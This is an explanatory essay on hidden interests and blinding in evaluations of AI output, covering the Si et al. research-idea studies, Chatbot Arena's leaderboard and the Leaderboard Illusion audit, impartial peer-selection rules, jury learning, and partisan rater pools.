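An earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), went further in hiding the source. It compared research proposals from a language model with proposals from specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds such models. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one proposal, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A panel of 79 researchers then wrote 298 blind reviews, scoring novelty, feasibility and other qualities from 1 to 10.

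Before the review, a language model rewrote the proposals in a single style. Its instructions allowed it only to change wording, punctuation and layout, and to replace informal phrases. Si read every rewritten human proposal to make sure the content was intact. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

That is a good result, but a small check can miss a moderate ability to tell AI proposals from human ones. If the experts had made 40 guesses, for example, a score of 50% would be compatible with a true accuracy of 35% to 65%. Length may also have remained a clue. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, and a model allowed to change only the wording has limited room to close that gap.

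Rewriting can remove information that a reviewer would want. A muddled sentence may show that the author hasn't thought a step through, and a fluent paraphrase hides this. An offhand remark that a method "will probably break on long inputs" may become a neutral limitation, so the reviewer no longer sees how worried the author was. A language model probably changes text from a similar model less than it changes text from a person, so the human work would lose more. Checking that the content is still there doesn't rule out these losses.

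The method therefore makes sense for research proposals, where the idea matters more than the prose. It would ruin the Queneau experiment, in which people judged style, and remove much of what the GDPval experts valued in a slide deck.

### Asking the raters to guess

Drug trials can check whether blinding has held by asking participants which treatment they think they received. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia* describes this as the most common approach but notes that there is no established way to word the question or analyze the answers. In *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*, participants had to guess whether their device was real or sham and give a reason. The researchers then calculated Bang's blinding index, the share of correct guesses minus the share of incorrect ones. It is 0 when people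 guess at random and 1 when everyone is right.

*Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, counts a group as unblinded if its index is 0.2 or higher. If everyone has to guess, that means at least 60% guess correctly.

Researchers calculate the index separately for each group because a general tendency to guess one way can be mistaken for recognition. Suppose reviewers guess "human" for 70% of the human proposals and 70% of the AI ones. The index is then 0.4 for the human proposals and −0.4 for the AI ones. Someone who looked only at the human proposals would wrongly conclude that the reviewers had recognized them.

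In a study like GDPval, the expert would first rank the two deliverables and then say which one came from a machine, and why. Asking about the source before the ranking could prompt experts to look for clues. They would need to explain their guesses because a correct guess doesn't prove that the blinding failed. An expert who assumes that the better work is human will be right whenever the human's work is better. If she cites em dashes, the blinding is flawed, but if she cites a wrong total, she has probably just judged the quality of the work.

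The index and a label experiment together give an estimate of the remaining bias. Suppose 65% of experts guess correctly, which gives an index of 0.3, and a belief about the source shifts their choices by about 7 points in either direction. That is half of the swing that Haverals and Martin found. Correct and incorrect guesses shift the result in opposite directions, so the remaining bias is about 0.3 × 7, or 2 points. This estimate is probably too high for Haverals and Martin's readers, since a hunch should have less influence than a printed label, but it may be too low for professionals with a stake. Two points would bring Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% close to parity with the human experts, so the check seems worth the extra minute per comparison.

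### Reviewers who were also contestants

Even perfect blinding would have left one conflict of interest in the research-idea study. Of the 79 reviewers, 24 had also written a proposal. Each writer received $300, and the five whose proposals scored highest received another $1,000. Si and colleagues recused reviewers from judging their own proposals and any from their own institution, but the 24 who had written proposals could still affect their chances of a bonus through the scores they gave others.

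Suppose Ana's proposal is in sixth place with an average score of 6.3, and Ben's is in fifth. Two reviewers gave Ben's proposal 6 and 7, and Ana, the third, thinks it deserves 7, for an average of 6.67. If she gives it 5 instead, its average falls to 6.0 and she takes fifth place and the $1,000. She doesn't need to know the standings to see the advantage, because marking down a rival can't lower her own place and might raise it.

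Only human writers could win a bonus, so Ana gains nothing by marking down an AI proposal. If she could tell the two apart, she would mark down only the human ones, and the AI would look better than it was. Because blinding prevents this, her best strategy is to mark everything down, which affects both sides about equally. That protects the comparison between humans and AI, but Ana would still mark down Ben's proposal.

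There is no evidence that anyone did this, and the incentive was weak. The average reviewer wrote 3.8 reviews, and about 40% of all reviews were of human proposals, so a contestant would have scored only one or two of her 48 rivals. The incentive could matter much more in a smaller contest or one with larger prizes.

Hiding the evaluator's name doesn't solve the problem either. Moulin argues in *Impartial Peer Evaluation* that even an anonymous evaluator will consider how her report on a colleague affects her own standing in the group.

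### Taking away the reason to mark down a rival

Economists have looked for rules that prevent contestants from improving their own chances in this way. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, call an award rule impartial if what a person reports never affects whether that person wins. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) describes the best-known such rule, which comes from Alon and colleagues. The organizer randomly splits the contestants into two groups. Only the first group votes and only members of the second group can win, so no one's vote can affect whether they win.

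This wastes a lot of information. A deserving candidate has an even chance of being in the group that can win, and each of her supporters has an even chance of being in the group that votes. On average, the organizer sees only a quarter of the support for the best candidates. The rule guarantees that the winners' total support, averaged over the random splits, is at least a quarter of the best possible.

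Rules that involve no randomness do worse. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) reports that any such rule must sometimes choose someone with no nominations when others have some, or someone with one nomination when a rival has a nomination from everybody else. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (2023) reports that Alon and colleagues proved that no such rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible total when the number of winners is set in advance.

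Telling half of the contestants that they can't win seems harsh. A gentler version lets each group judge the other and gives each a fixed number of prizes. In the research-idea study, the organizers could have randomly split the writers on each topic into two groups, assigned three bonuses to one group and two to the other, and let contestants review only proposals from the other group. Ana could still review a proposal on her own topic, but her scores would only affect who wins in the other group. The drawback is that the best five proposals may not be divided three and two between the groups. With a random split, about four of them would win on average, which is much better than the worst-case guarantee.

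*Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) describes a more flexible method, in which stronger groups get more winners. Every reviewer distributes the same total number of points, all to people outside their own group. Reviewers therefore can't change how many points their own group receives, or its expected number of winners. The organizer can also put people who might collude, such as members of the same laboratory, into the same group, where they can't score each other.

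A simpler option was to award the bonuses using only the scores of the 55 reviewers who hadn't entered. This is recusal again, and it would have cut the average number of reviews per human proposal from about 2.4 to about 1.7, assuming contestants reviewed as many proposals as the other reviewers did. Some proposals might have been judged on a single review.

Holzman and Moulin assume that people care only about whether they themselves win, and all of these rules address just that motive. Someone who wants a friend or a school of thought to win has as much reason to misreport as before.

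### What the statistics can subtract

Some reviewers are stricter than others. If strict reviewers happened to get more of the human proposals, the AI's proposals would look better even if they weren't. Si and colleagues tested for this by analyzing the scores in three ways.

| What counts as one observation | Number of observations | AI's lead in novelty |
|---|---|---|
| A review | 109 of AI proposals, 119 of human ones | 0.80 |
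| A proposal, using its average score | 49 of each | 0.76 |
| A reviewer, using the difference between their average scores for AI and human proposals | 70 | 0.94 |

The AI's lead was statistically significant each time. On feasibility the AI proposals scored slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance.

The comparison within reviewers deals with strictness directly. Add a term $a_i$ to the rating equation for the points that reviewer $i$ gives or withholds on everything:

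$$y_{ij} = a_i + q_j + b_i t_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $t_j$ is 1 for an AI proposal and 0 for a human one. Subtracting a reviewer's average for human proposals from their average for AI proposals removes $a_i$, and with it the effect of a contestant like Ana who marks everything down by the same amount. But $b_i$, the reviewer's bias for or against AI work, remains in full. If the reviewers share such a bias, it becomes part of the reported lead, and only the blinding guards against that.

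The direction of the bias isn't obvious. NLP researchers might resent a machine that has better ideas than they do, but some would be pleased because they build these machines.

### When the ideas met reality

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a follow-up study, found a problem unrelated to who knew the source. It randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one proposal each, 24 from the AI and 19 from humans. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote a short paper on each. A new panel of 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished projects.

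The average overall score fell from 5.38 to 3.41 for the AI proposals and from 4.60 to 3.97 for the human ones. On expected effectiveness, the AI proposals lost 1.88 points and the human ones only 0.05. The AI proposals' scores fell significantly further on all four measures that the two studies shared. Chance may explain a little of this, because the AI proposals in the follow-up had started with a slightly higher overall score than the average AI proposal in the first study, and unusually high scores tend to fall when measured again.

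The human projects ended up ahead. Their lead is statistically significant on most measures if each review counts as a separate observation, but on none if each project counts as one. The second analysis is more cautious, because reviews of the same project aren't independent.

The blind was probably stronger in the follow-up, since a human researcher had written up every project and the style revealed little about where the idea came from. But the first panel was blind too, and it still seems to have overrated the AI proposals. The most likely reason is ordinary error, since a proposal can sound effective until somebody runs the experiment. Hiding the source doesn't correct this kind of error, and adding more reviewers won't either if they all find the same proposals convincing. The second panel could base its ratings on experimental results, which the first panel didn't have.

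### When the stake is in the content

Suppose a small business asks for advice on a lease. One memo recommends hiring a lawyer to negotiate, and the other explains how the owner can negotiate alone. A lawyer who grades the two memos has a content interest in the first, whoever wrote it. Similarly, the reviewers in the research-idea study chose which topics to review. This made them better informed, but some may have had methods of their own to defend.

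Even in a perfectly blind study, a content interest can produce an apparent bias against AI. Suppose 60% of AI memos and 20% of human memos tell clients to handle the matter themselves, and lawyers take one point off for that advice. The AI memos then lose an average of 0.4 more points than the human ones, although no lawyer knows which are which.

Researchers need two experiments to separate the two interests. They can measure the source interest by showing the same memo under different labels, as Haverals and Martin did with Queneau. They can measure the content interest by hiding the source and comparing two groups of experts, one of which has less to gain from the recommendation. Retired lawyers, for example, still know the law but no longer need clients. If practicing lawyers take off a point for do-it-yourself advice and retired lawyers take off a quarter of a point, the difference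 is a rough estimate of the content interest. The estimate may well be too low, because people can stay loyal to a profession after they leave it.

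## Blinding in public: anonymous votes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Arena, the public leaderboard once called Chatbot Arena, takes votes from anyone who opens its website. Some voters may own shares in an AI company or have bet on the result. OpenAI could have asked the experts it recruited to grade GDPval about their interests, but Arena doesn't know who its voters are, so it can hardly recuse them. Its main protection is to hide the models' names until after the vote.

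### From a prompt to a rank

Visitors vote for one of the two answers to their prompt or declare a tie. The site then shows both models' names and draws a new pair for the next vote. Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them side by side, but Arena's public ranking counts only votes cast while the models were anonymous.

An answer can reveal which model wrote it by mentioning the model's name. Arena discards the vote when that happens, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities and institutes.

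Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to the remaining votes. It multiplies each score by a constant and adds a starting value, which gives numbers like chess Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are better by a statistically clear margin, so several models can share first place.

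Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a new model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Arena may show some models more often than others, but it reweights the votes to keep this from biasing the scores.

### How well the blind holds

Researchers have found that models can be recognizable from their answers, so Arena's blinding can fail, much as GDPval's could. Suppose 5% of the voters in a model's battles recognize it and always vote for it, while everyone else splits evenly. The model then wins 52.5% of its battles and gains about 17 rating points.

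Singh and colleagues credit Arena with substantial efforts to prevent abuse. It tries to detect malicious users, screens out bots and limits votes from each internet address. These measures make it harder for one person to vote thousands of times. They don't stop an enthusiast who recognizes a favorite model and votes for it once, though one such vote does very little damage.

Arena could measure how well its blinding works by asking voters to guess which models they compared, as some drug trials ask participants to guess which treatment they received. The site could ask after the vote but before it reveals the names.

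### Removing the pull of long answers

Hiding the names doesn't stop voters from preferring long answers with headings and bullet points. This is a taste, not a stake, but a company can profit from it by training its models to write that way. Arena's remedy is style control, which adds the length and formatting of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model as extra terms. In a simple form, the chance that model A beats model B becomes

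$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 \Delta_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 \Delta_{\text{format}}\big).$$

The two $\beta$ terms are the models' scores, and the $\Delta$ terms are the differences between the two answers in length and formatting. Each $\gamma$ measures how strongly one of these differences influences voters. The fit estimates the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ terms together from the same votes, and the ranking uses only the $\beta$ terms.

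Suppose A and B are equally good, A writes the longer answer in 80% of their battles, and voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time. A then wins 60% of the battles in which its answer is longer and 40% of those in which it is shorter, which is 56% overall (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). Without style control, A would be 42 points ahead. With style control, if $\Delta_{\text{length}}$ is 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, a length effect of 0.41 accounts for both win rates, and the two models get the same score.

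This works because A sometimes writes the shorter answer. If A's answers were always longer, A being the better model or a bias toward length would explain the votes equally well. Brand loyalty poses this problem because a model has the same brand in every battle. Anonymous votes alone could not distinguish a general liking for the brand from a higher score for the model, so Arena has to hide the brand from voters.

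The side-by-side votes might help to estimate that liking, since those voters know the models' names. Arena could compare how the same two models fare with and without names, as Haverals and Martin did with their labels. The estimate would be rough, because people who choose which models to compare may differ from those who accept a random pair.

Style control also depends on Arena's judgment that length should not count, which the votes can't settle and voters might disagree with. The votes may show that longer answers win more often, but some long answers win because they include a step that the short ones leave out. Subtracting the whole effect of length would remove some real quality along with the bias.

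### Private tests before Llama 4

Companies can test models on Arena before releasing them. Arena gives each unreleased model a codename, collects votes and shares the results privately with the company. If the company releases the model, the score can go on the public leaderboard under its official name. Otherwise the score stays private. A company can therefore test several variants and release only the one that scored best.

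Singh and colleagues examined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 public models from 42 providers. Because the records left out private tests, they also collected 5,864 battles themselves between January and March 2025. They found 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. On a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, they found another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because they had to infer who owned each variant and could not attribute 14.

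Another problem with Llama 4 was that Meta's leaderboard entry, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, differed from the version it released to the public. Even if voters judged the entry perfectly, their votes could have been a poor guide to the public version. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed a match between the listed and released versions. Arena now lists a model before its general release only if the company confirms in writing that the two versions are identical, and it removes the model if they turn out to differ.

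Arena disputes much of the audit. In its published reply, it argues that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that larger laboratories submit more because they develop more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, by its count two to three times as many as for laboratories such as xAI and OpenAI. It also rejects the charge that it had an unstated policy, because its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

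LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, did publish a policy that month limiting the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. But in its reply, Arena promises that a future version of the policy will "explicitly state" that companies may test several variants. This suggests that the old version was unclear on this point, and a small laboratory that didn't know about the option could hardly have used it.

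Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, as the audit discloses, and Arena's business depends on trust in its rankings. But anyone can check the central argument about private testing with a little probability theory.

### How impartial votes can produce an inflated score

Suppose a company tests ten variants, each with a true score of 1,300, and every voter is blind and impartial. The measured scores still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points. This is realistic for about 1,200 votes per variant if the opponents are as strong as the variants and their own scores are well established.

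Each variant has an even chance of scoring below 1,300. The chance that all ten do is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so the best score is almost certain to be too high. More generally, if $F(x)$ is the chance that one variant scores no more than $x$, the chance that the best of $N$ scores no more than $x$ is $F(x)^N$. Singh and colleagues use this to prove that the best score is too high on average whenever there is any noise. With normally distributed noise, the expected excess for ten variants is 1.54 standard deviations, or about 15 points.

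| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score | Chance that the best score is at least 10 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 16% |
| 2 | 6 points | 29% |
| 5 | 12 points | 58% |
| 10 | 15 points | 82% |
| 27 | 20 points | 99% |
| 50 | 22 points | more than 99% |

Against an equally good opponent, 15 extra points imply only a 52% chance of winning instead of 50%, but scores on the leaderboard are so close together that this can change a model's rank. In March 2025 Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them.

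Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap and that the gap is statistical noise. This is correct, since each score was uncertain by about 20 points in either direction, but it doesn't answer the objection to private testing, because a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from noise.

Arena has a better case on the size of the effect. The audit's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. Arena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method behind the table gives 14 points for that case, or somewhat less if there are ties. Arena's estimate therefore seems about right for variants of equal quality.

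Real variants also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. If true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten measured scores will be about 22 points above the average variant's true score, with half of that lead due to quality and half to noise.

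Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. That is a reasonable defense of the part of the lead that is real. However, a competitor that tested only one variant did not get that help. The winning variant is also the best at pleasing Arena's visitors, whose preferences may differ from those of other users.

New votes correct the part due to luck. A score based only on votes cast after the company chooses a variant is not inflated by that choice. If Arena pools old and new votes, the excess shrinks more slowly. In the example with ten variants, 2,000 new votes would reduce it from 15 points to about 6.

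In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under its current policy, Arena marks the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until there are "enough fresh votes", but it doesn't give a number.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to go further by permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each company to a fixed number of private variants, such as three at a time. Arena still allows several variants and lets a company withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but not a public one. Arena, then called LMArena, said it publishes scores only for public models so that other people can check them.

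That reason doesn't prevent Arena from publishing the number of variants beside the score of the one the company released. Singh and colleagues want companies to disclose this number too. Readers who saw "best of 27" could discount the score themselves, at least until enough new votes came in.

### Who learns from the votes

Battles also give companies data. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt that visitors send to that model and can use those prompts to prepare for later battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% between them, and the 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

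Part of the difference comes from how often Arena shows each model. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of the battles in the researchers' sample, while no model from Reka, a small company, exceeded 3.3%. Private variants also increase a company's share of the prompts. Cohere's rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Arena answered that open models account for 40.9% of the leaderboard's battles, and that the audit's much lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The audit's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure, so much of the disagreement is about which models count as open. Because Llama and Gemma come from Meta and Google, a large share for open models doesn't mean that small laboratories get much of the data.

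The reply also explains that Arena shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. Reweighting the votes may keep this from distorting the scores, but it doesn't give the other companies the prompts they missed.

Singh and colleagues tested whether such data help by training three versions of a small Cohere model, each with a different share of Arena data in its training mix. An AI model compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The researchers also tested all three versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

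| Arena data in the training mix | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions scored by an AI judge, not by human votes, so the result is weak evidence about Arena's leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings of models correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But a correlation across many models doesn't guarantee that one model's gain from extra training would carry over in full to the leaderboard.

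Some gain is still likely, because visitors often repeat each other's questions. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A voter who doesn't know which company made each model may well prefer the one whose developers have already seen the question.

### The platform's own interests

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. According to The Next Web (2026), two postdoctoral researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, founded the company with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who had advised the project, and incorporated it in April 2025. It took its current name in January 2026. By June it had 10 million visitors a month and had collected 82 million votes, according to the market-research firm Sacra.

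Arena's owners now include many venture capital firms. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round, and earlier backers such as Andreessen Horowitz and Felicis also invested, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena said its annualized revenue had passed $100 million.

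That revenue comes partly from companies that Arena ranks. In a press release, LMArena (2026) said that it sells evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. Sacra points out that Arena's growth depends on how actively laboratories test and release models. Arena therefore has a commercial reason to welcome frequent testing and stay on good terms with the largest laboratories.

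None of this shows that Arena has ever changed a score to please a customer, and the audit doesn't claim that it has. Arena also has a strong reason to avoid such a scandal, because it sells evaluations that people need to trust. It publishes the code for its rankings, so outsiders can check the calculation. But it releases only a fraction of its data, and Singh and colleagues found that the releases they examined left out the private battles. Outsiders who rerun the code on such data can't tell how many variants a developer tested and dropped.

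Hiding the names reduces much of the effect of brand loyalty on votes, but the people who make the other decisions know who made each model. This was true of Meta's staff when they chose which variant to enter, and it is true of Arena's staff when they decide how often to show a model or when to retire it. The audit found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired.

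Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, which makes decisions to retire them easier to question. It has kept more discretion over how often models appear. Arena promises in its policy to treat public models roughly equally, but allows adjustments for "overall user experience". The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of showing new or leading models more often. A fixed formula for these adjustments, published in advance, would leave less room for favoring a customer, even though Arena's staff would still know who owned each model.

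## Choosing the jury: models that predict how a selected panel would vote

Arena's leaderboard reflects the mix of people who like to test chatbots. A developer that knows something about its annotators can choose the mix instead. For example, it could weight Democrats and Republicans equally so that their content interests in political answers, which blinding doesn't remove, counteract each other.

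Jury learning lets a developer predict how a selected panel would vote, using ratings it already has. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it on software that flags toxic comments on social media. Such software usually learns from the majority's label for each comment, so a small minority of raters can be outvoted nearly every time, even on comments aimed at their own group.

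### How a simulated jury reaches a verdict

The method starts with a model that predicts how each annotator would rate a comment that nobody in the pool has seen. The model works much like film recommendation software. It represents the comment, the annotator and the annotator's groups as lists of numbers, and learns from past ratings how to combine them. The group information helps when an annotator has rated only a few comments, and the individual information lets a prediction differ from the group's average.

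The developer then fills 12 seats, the usual size of an American jury. A seat can go to any woman in the pool, to any Black conservative, or to one particular annotator. The software randomly picks people who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and takes the average. It does this for 100 juries and reports the median of those averages. It can also show how often the juries disagreed, for example that 85% of juries with this composition would call a comment toxic.

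The median protects the verdict from an unusual draw of jurors, but not from the bias of a group that has seats on every jury. Suppose four of the 12 seats go to a group whose members rate an item 1.5 points too high. Every jury's average is then 0.5 points too high, and so is the median of those averages. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the method copes well with errors about a few jurors and less well with errors that affect most of them.

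The model was trained on an existing dataset of 107,620 comments. Five annotators from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators rating the same comment disagreed about 36% of the time.

On new comments, the jury model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction for everyone, was off by 0.90. A version of the jury model given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so less than a third of the improvement came from group membership, and a label such as "conservative" is a fairly weak predictor of how a juror will vote.

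The ordinary classifier was also less accurate for some groups than others. Its average error was 0.87 for White annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, compared with 0.60 and 0.65 for jury learning. Gordon and colleagues then tested whole panels, using 550 groups of ten annotators who had rated the same comment. The predicted average was off by 0.27 points with jury learning and 0.41 with the ordinary classifier.

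These figures measure how well the software reproduces people's ratings, which may themselves be biased. An annotator can't vote strategically on a comment she never sees. But if she has always marked comments from the other party as toxic, an accurate model will predict that she would mark new ones as toxic too.

### What the moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to fill the 12 seats by gender, race and political affiliation, and could analyze 16 of the juries. The annotators behind the original dataset were 74% White. Compared with those annotators, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people.

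On average, 13.6% of these juries' verdicts differed from those of the ordinary classifier. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments where the verdicts differed, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

The 13.6% may well overstate the influence of jury composition, because the comparison both changed the people on the juries and replaced the model with a more accurate one. Gordon and colleagues could have isolated the effect of composition by running the jury model a second time with the dataset's original proportions.

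### Balance requires opposed biases of known size

A developer who wants biases to cancel has to know how large they are. Suppose a share $w$ of the seats goes to a group with bias $b_1$ and the rest to a group with bias $b_2$. On an item that touches the interest, the rating equation implies that the jury's average is off by

$$w\,b_1 + (1-w)\,b_2.$$

If the two groups have biases of +1 and −1, a jury with equal numbers from each makes no error. If the biases are +1.5 and −0.5, the same jury rates items 0.5 too high, and to correct this the developer would have to give the first group only three of the 12 seats. But the ratings can look identical in both cases. In every row of the table below, one group rates an item 7 and the other rates it 5, so an evenly split jury gives it 6.

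| Biases of the two groups | True quality | Error of an equal jury | Seats that would remove the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 6.0 | 0 | 6 and 6 |
| +1.5 and −0.5 | 5.5 | +0.5 | 3 and 9 |
| +2.5 and +0.5 | 4.5 | +1.5 | None |

In the last row, both groups rate the item too high, so every possible jury does too. The developer's best option is to give all 12 seats to the less biased group, which still rates the item half a point too high. To find out which row applies, the developer needs an anchor, meaning an outside fact such as a verified answer for some items. Without one, giving two parties equal seats amounts to assuming that their biases are equal and opposite.

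Equal and opposite biases don't fully cancel when raters choose between two answers instead of scoring them. Suppose answer A is one point better than B on the Bradley–Terry scale, but half of the raters add a point to A and the other half subtract one. The first half choose A 88% of the time and the second half 50%, so A gets 69% of the votes, compared with 73% from unbiased raters. A still wins, but a reward model fitted to these votes would estimate its lead at about 0.8 points instead of 1.

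### How much the pool changes a language model

Jury learning reweights people after they have given their ratings. A developer can also recruit a balanced pool, or change the mix of feedback it trains a language model on. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, aiming for balance in gender, age, ethnicity and politics. Each person read five answers to gender-related prompts and rated each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

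The researchers then trained separate copies of seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Training on liberals' ratings improved emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points more than training on conservatives' ratings. The gap between White and Black raters was 4.7 points. On toxicity, training on women's ratings gave 3.4 points more improvement than training on men's.

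The rule for combining ratings had a larger effect. Training on every rating, including those that conflicted, reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's rating. A majority vote discards the minority's view of each answer, so a developer who recruits a balanced pool could lose much of the benefit by using one.

Raters within a group also disagreed a lot. For toxicity, Ali and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 in each of the six groups, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Two or three conservatives therefore can't represent conservatives in general, and a small panel may be unbalanced even when each group has the same number of seats.

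In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tested a much more lopsided pool. They trained two copies of the same model on feedback simulated from opinion surveys. One copy's audience was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other's was the reverse. They then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

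Over five runs, copies of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to an average of 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. Random variation in training may explain some of this divergence. But in every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular among Democrats.

The effect can also spread to other topics. When the training left out a whole area, such as foreign policy, the Qwen copies still differed on it in the expected political direction on average, although the other two models did so less consistently. A developer who chooses a jury for questions about welfare may therefore influence answers on subjects the jury never considered.

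In an experiment with a still smaller model, Törnberg and colleagues replaced part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population, which made the copies more alike.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions the two copies answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

They ran each condition only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Both copies also inherit any leaning that the whole population has.

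A pool of raters can become lopsided without anyone planning it. Törnberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, while Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude. If each company trains on feedback from its own customers, people's choice of model in effect determines who sits on each company's jury.

A developer could avoid recruiting people by telling a language model to judge as a member of some group, but *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports discouraging results. For ratings of politeness, the instruction moved the model's ratings in the group's actual direction for only 5 of 11 demographic profiles, about what chance would produce. It tended to push all the ratings up or down, regardless of which group it named. Jury learning has the advantage of starting from real people's past ratings.

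### Democrats and Republicans as judges of the same answers

People with opposed interests can sometimes settle a question even when nobody knows how biased each of them is. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the political slant of answers from 24 language models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of answers on 30 political topics without seeing the models' names. Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that respondents compared two answers, said whether one, both or neither was biased, and gave the direction of any bias.

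Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The size of the slant varied considerably. Fox Business reports averages of −0.17 for OpenAI's o3 and −0.02 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a scale where negative numbers mean a slant toward Democrats.

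Suppose Republicans rate a model's slant at −0.3 and Democrats rate it at −0.1, where negative means left. If Republicans exaggerate a left slant and Democrats play it down, the true value lies between the two, so the model must slant left. The average of −0.2 is right only if the two biases are equally large. Community Notes, the public fact-checking program on X, also relies on agreement between people who usually disagree.

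This argument fails if the two parties share a bias. Respondents presumably knew that the answers came from AI, and public complaints about "woke AI" may have led people in both parties to expect a left slant. Both American parties might also see a position as moderate when people in another country would see it as quite right-wing.

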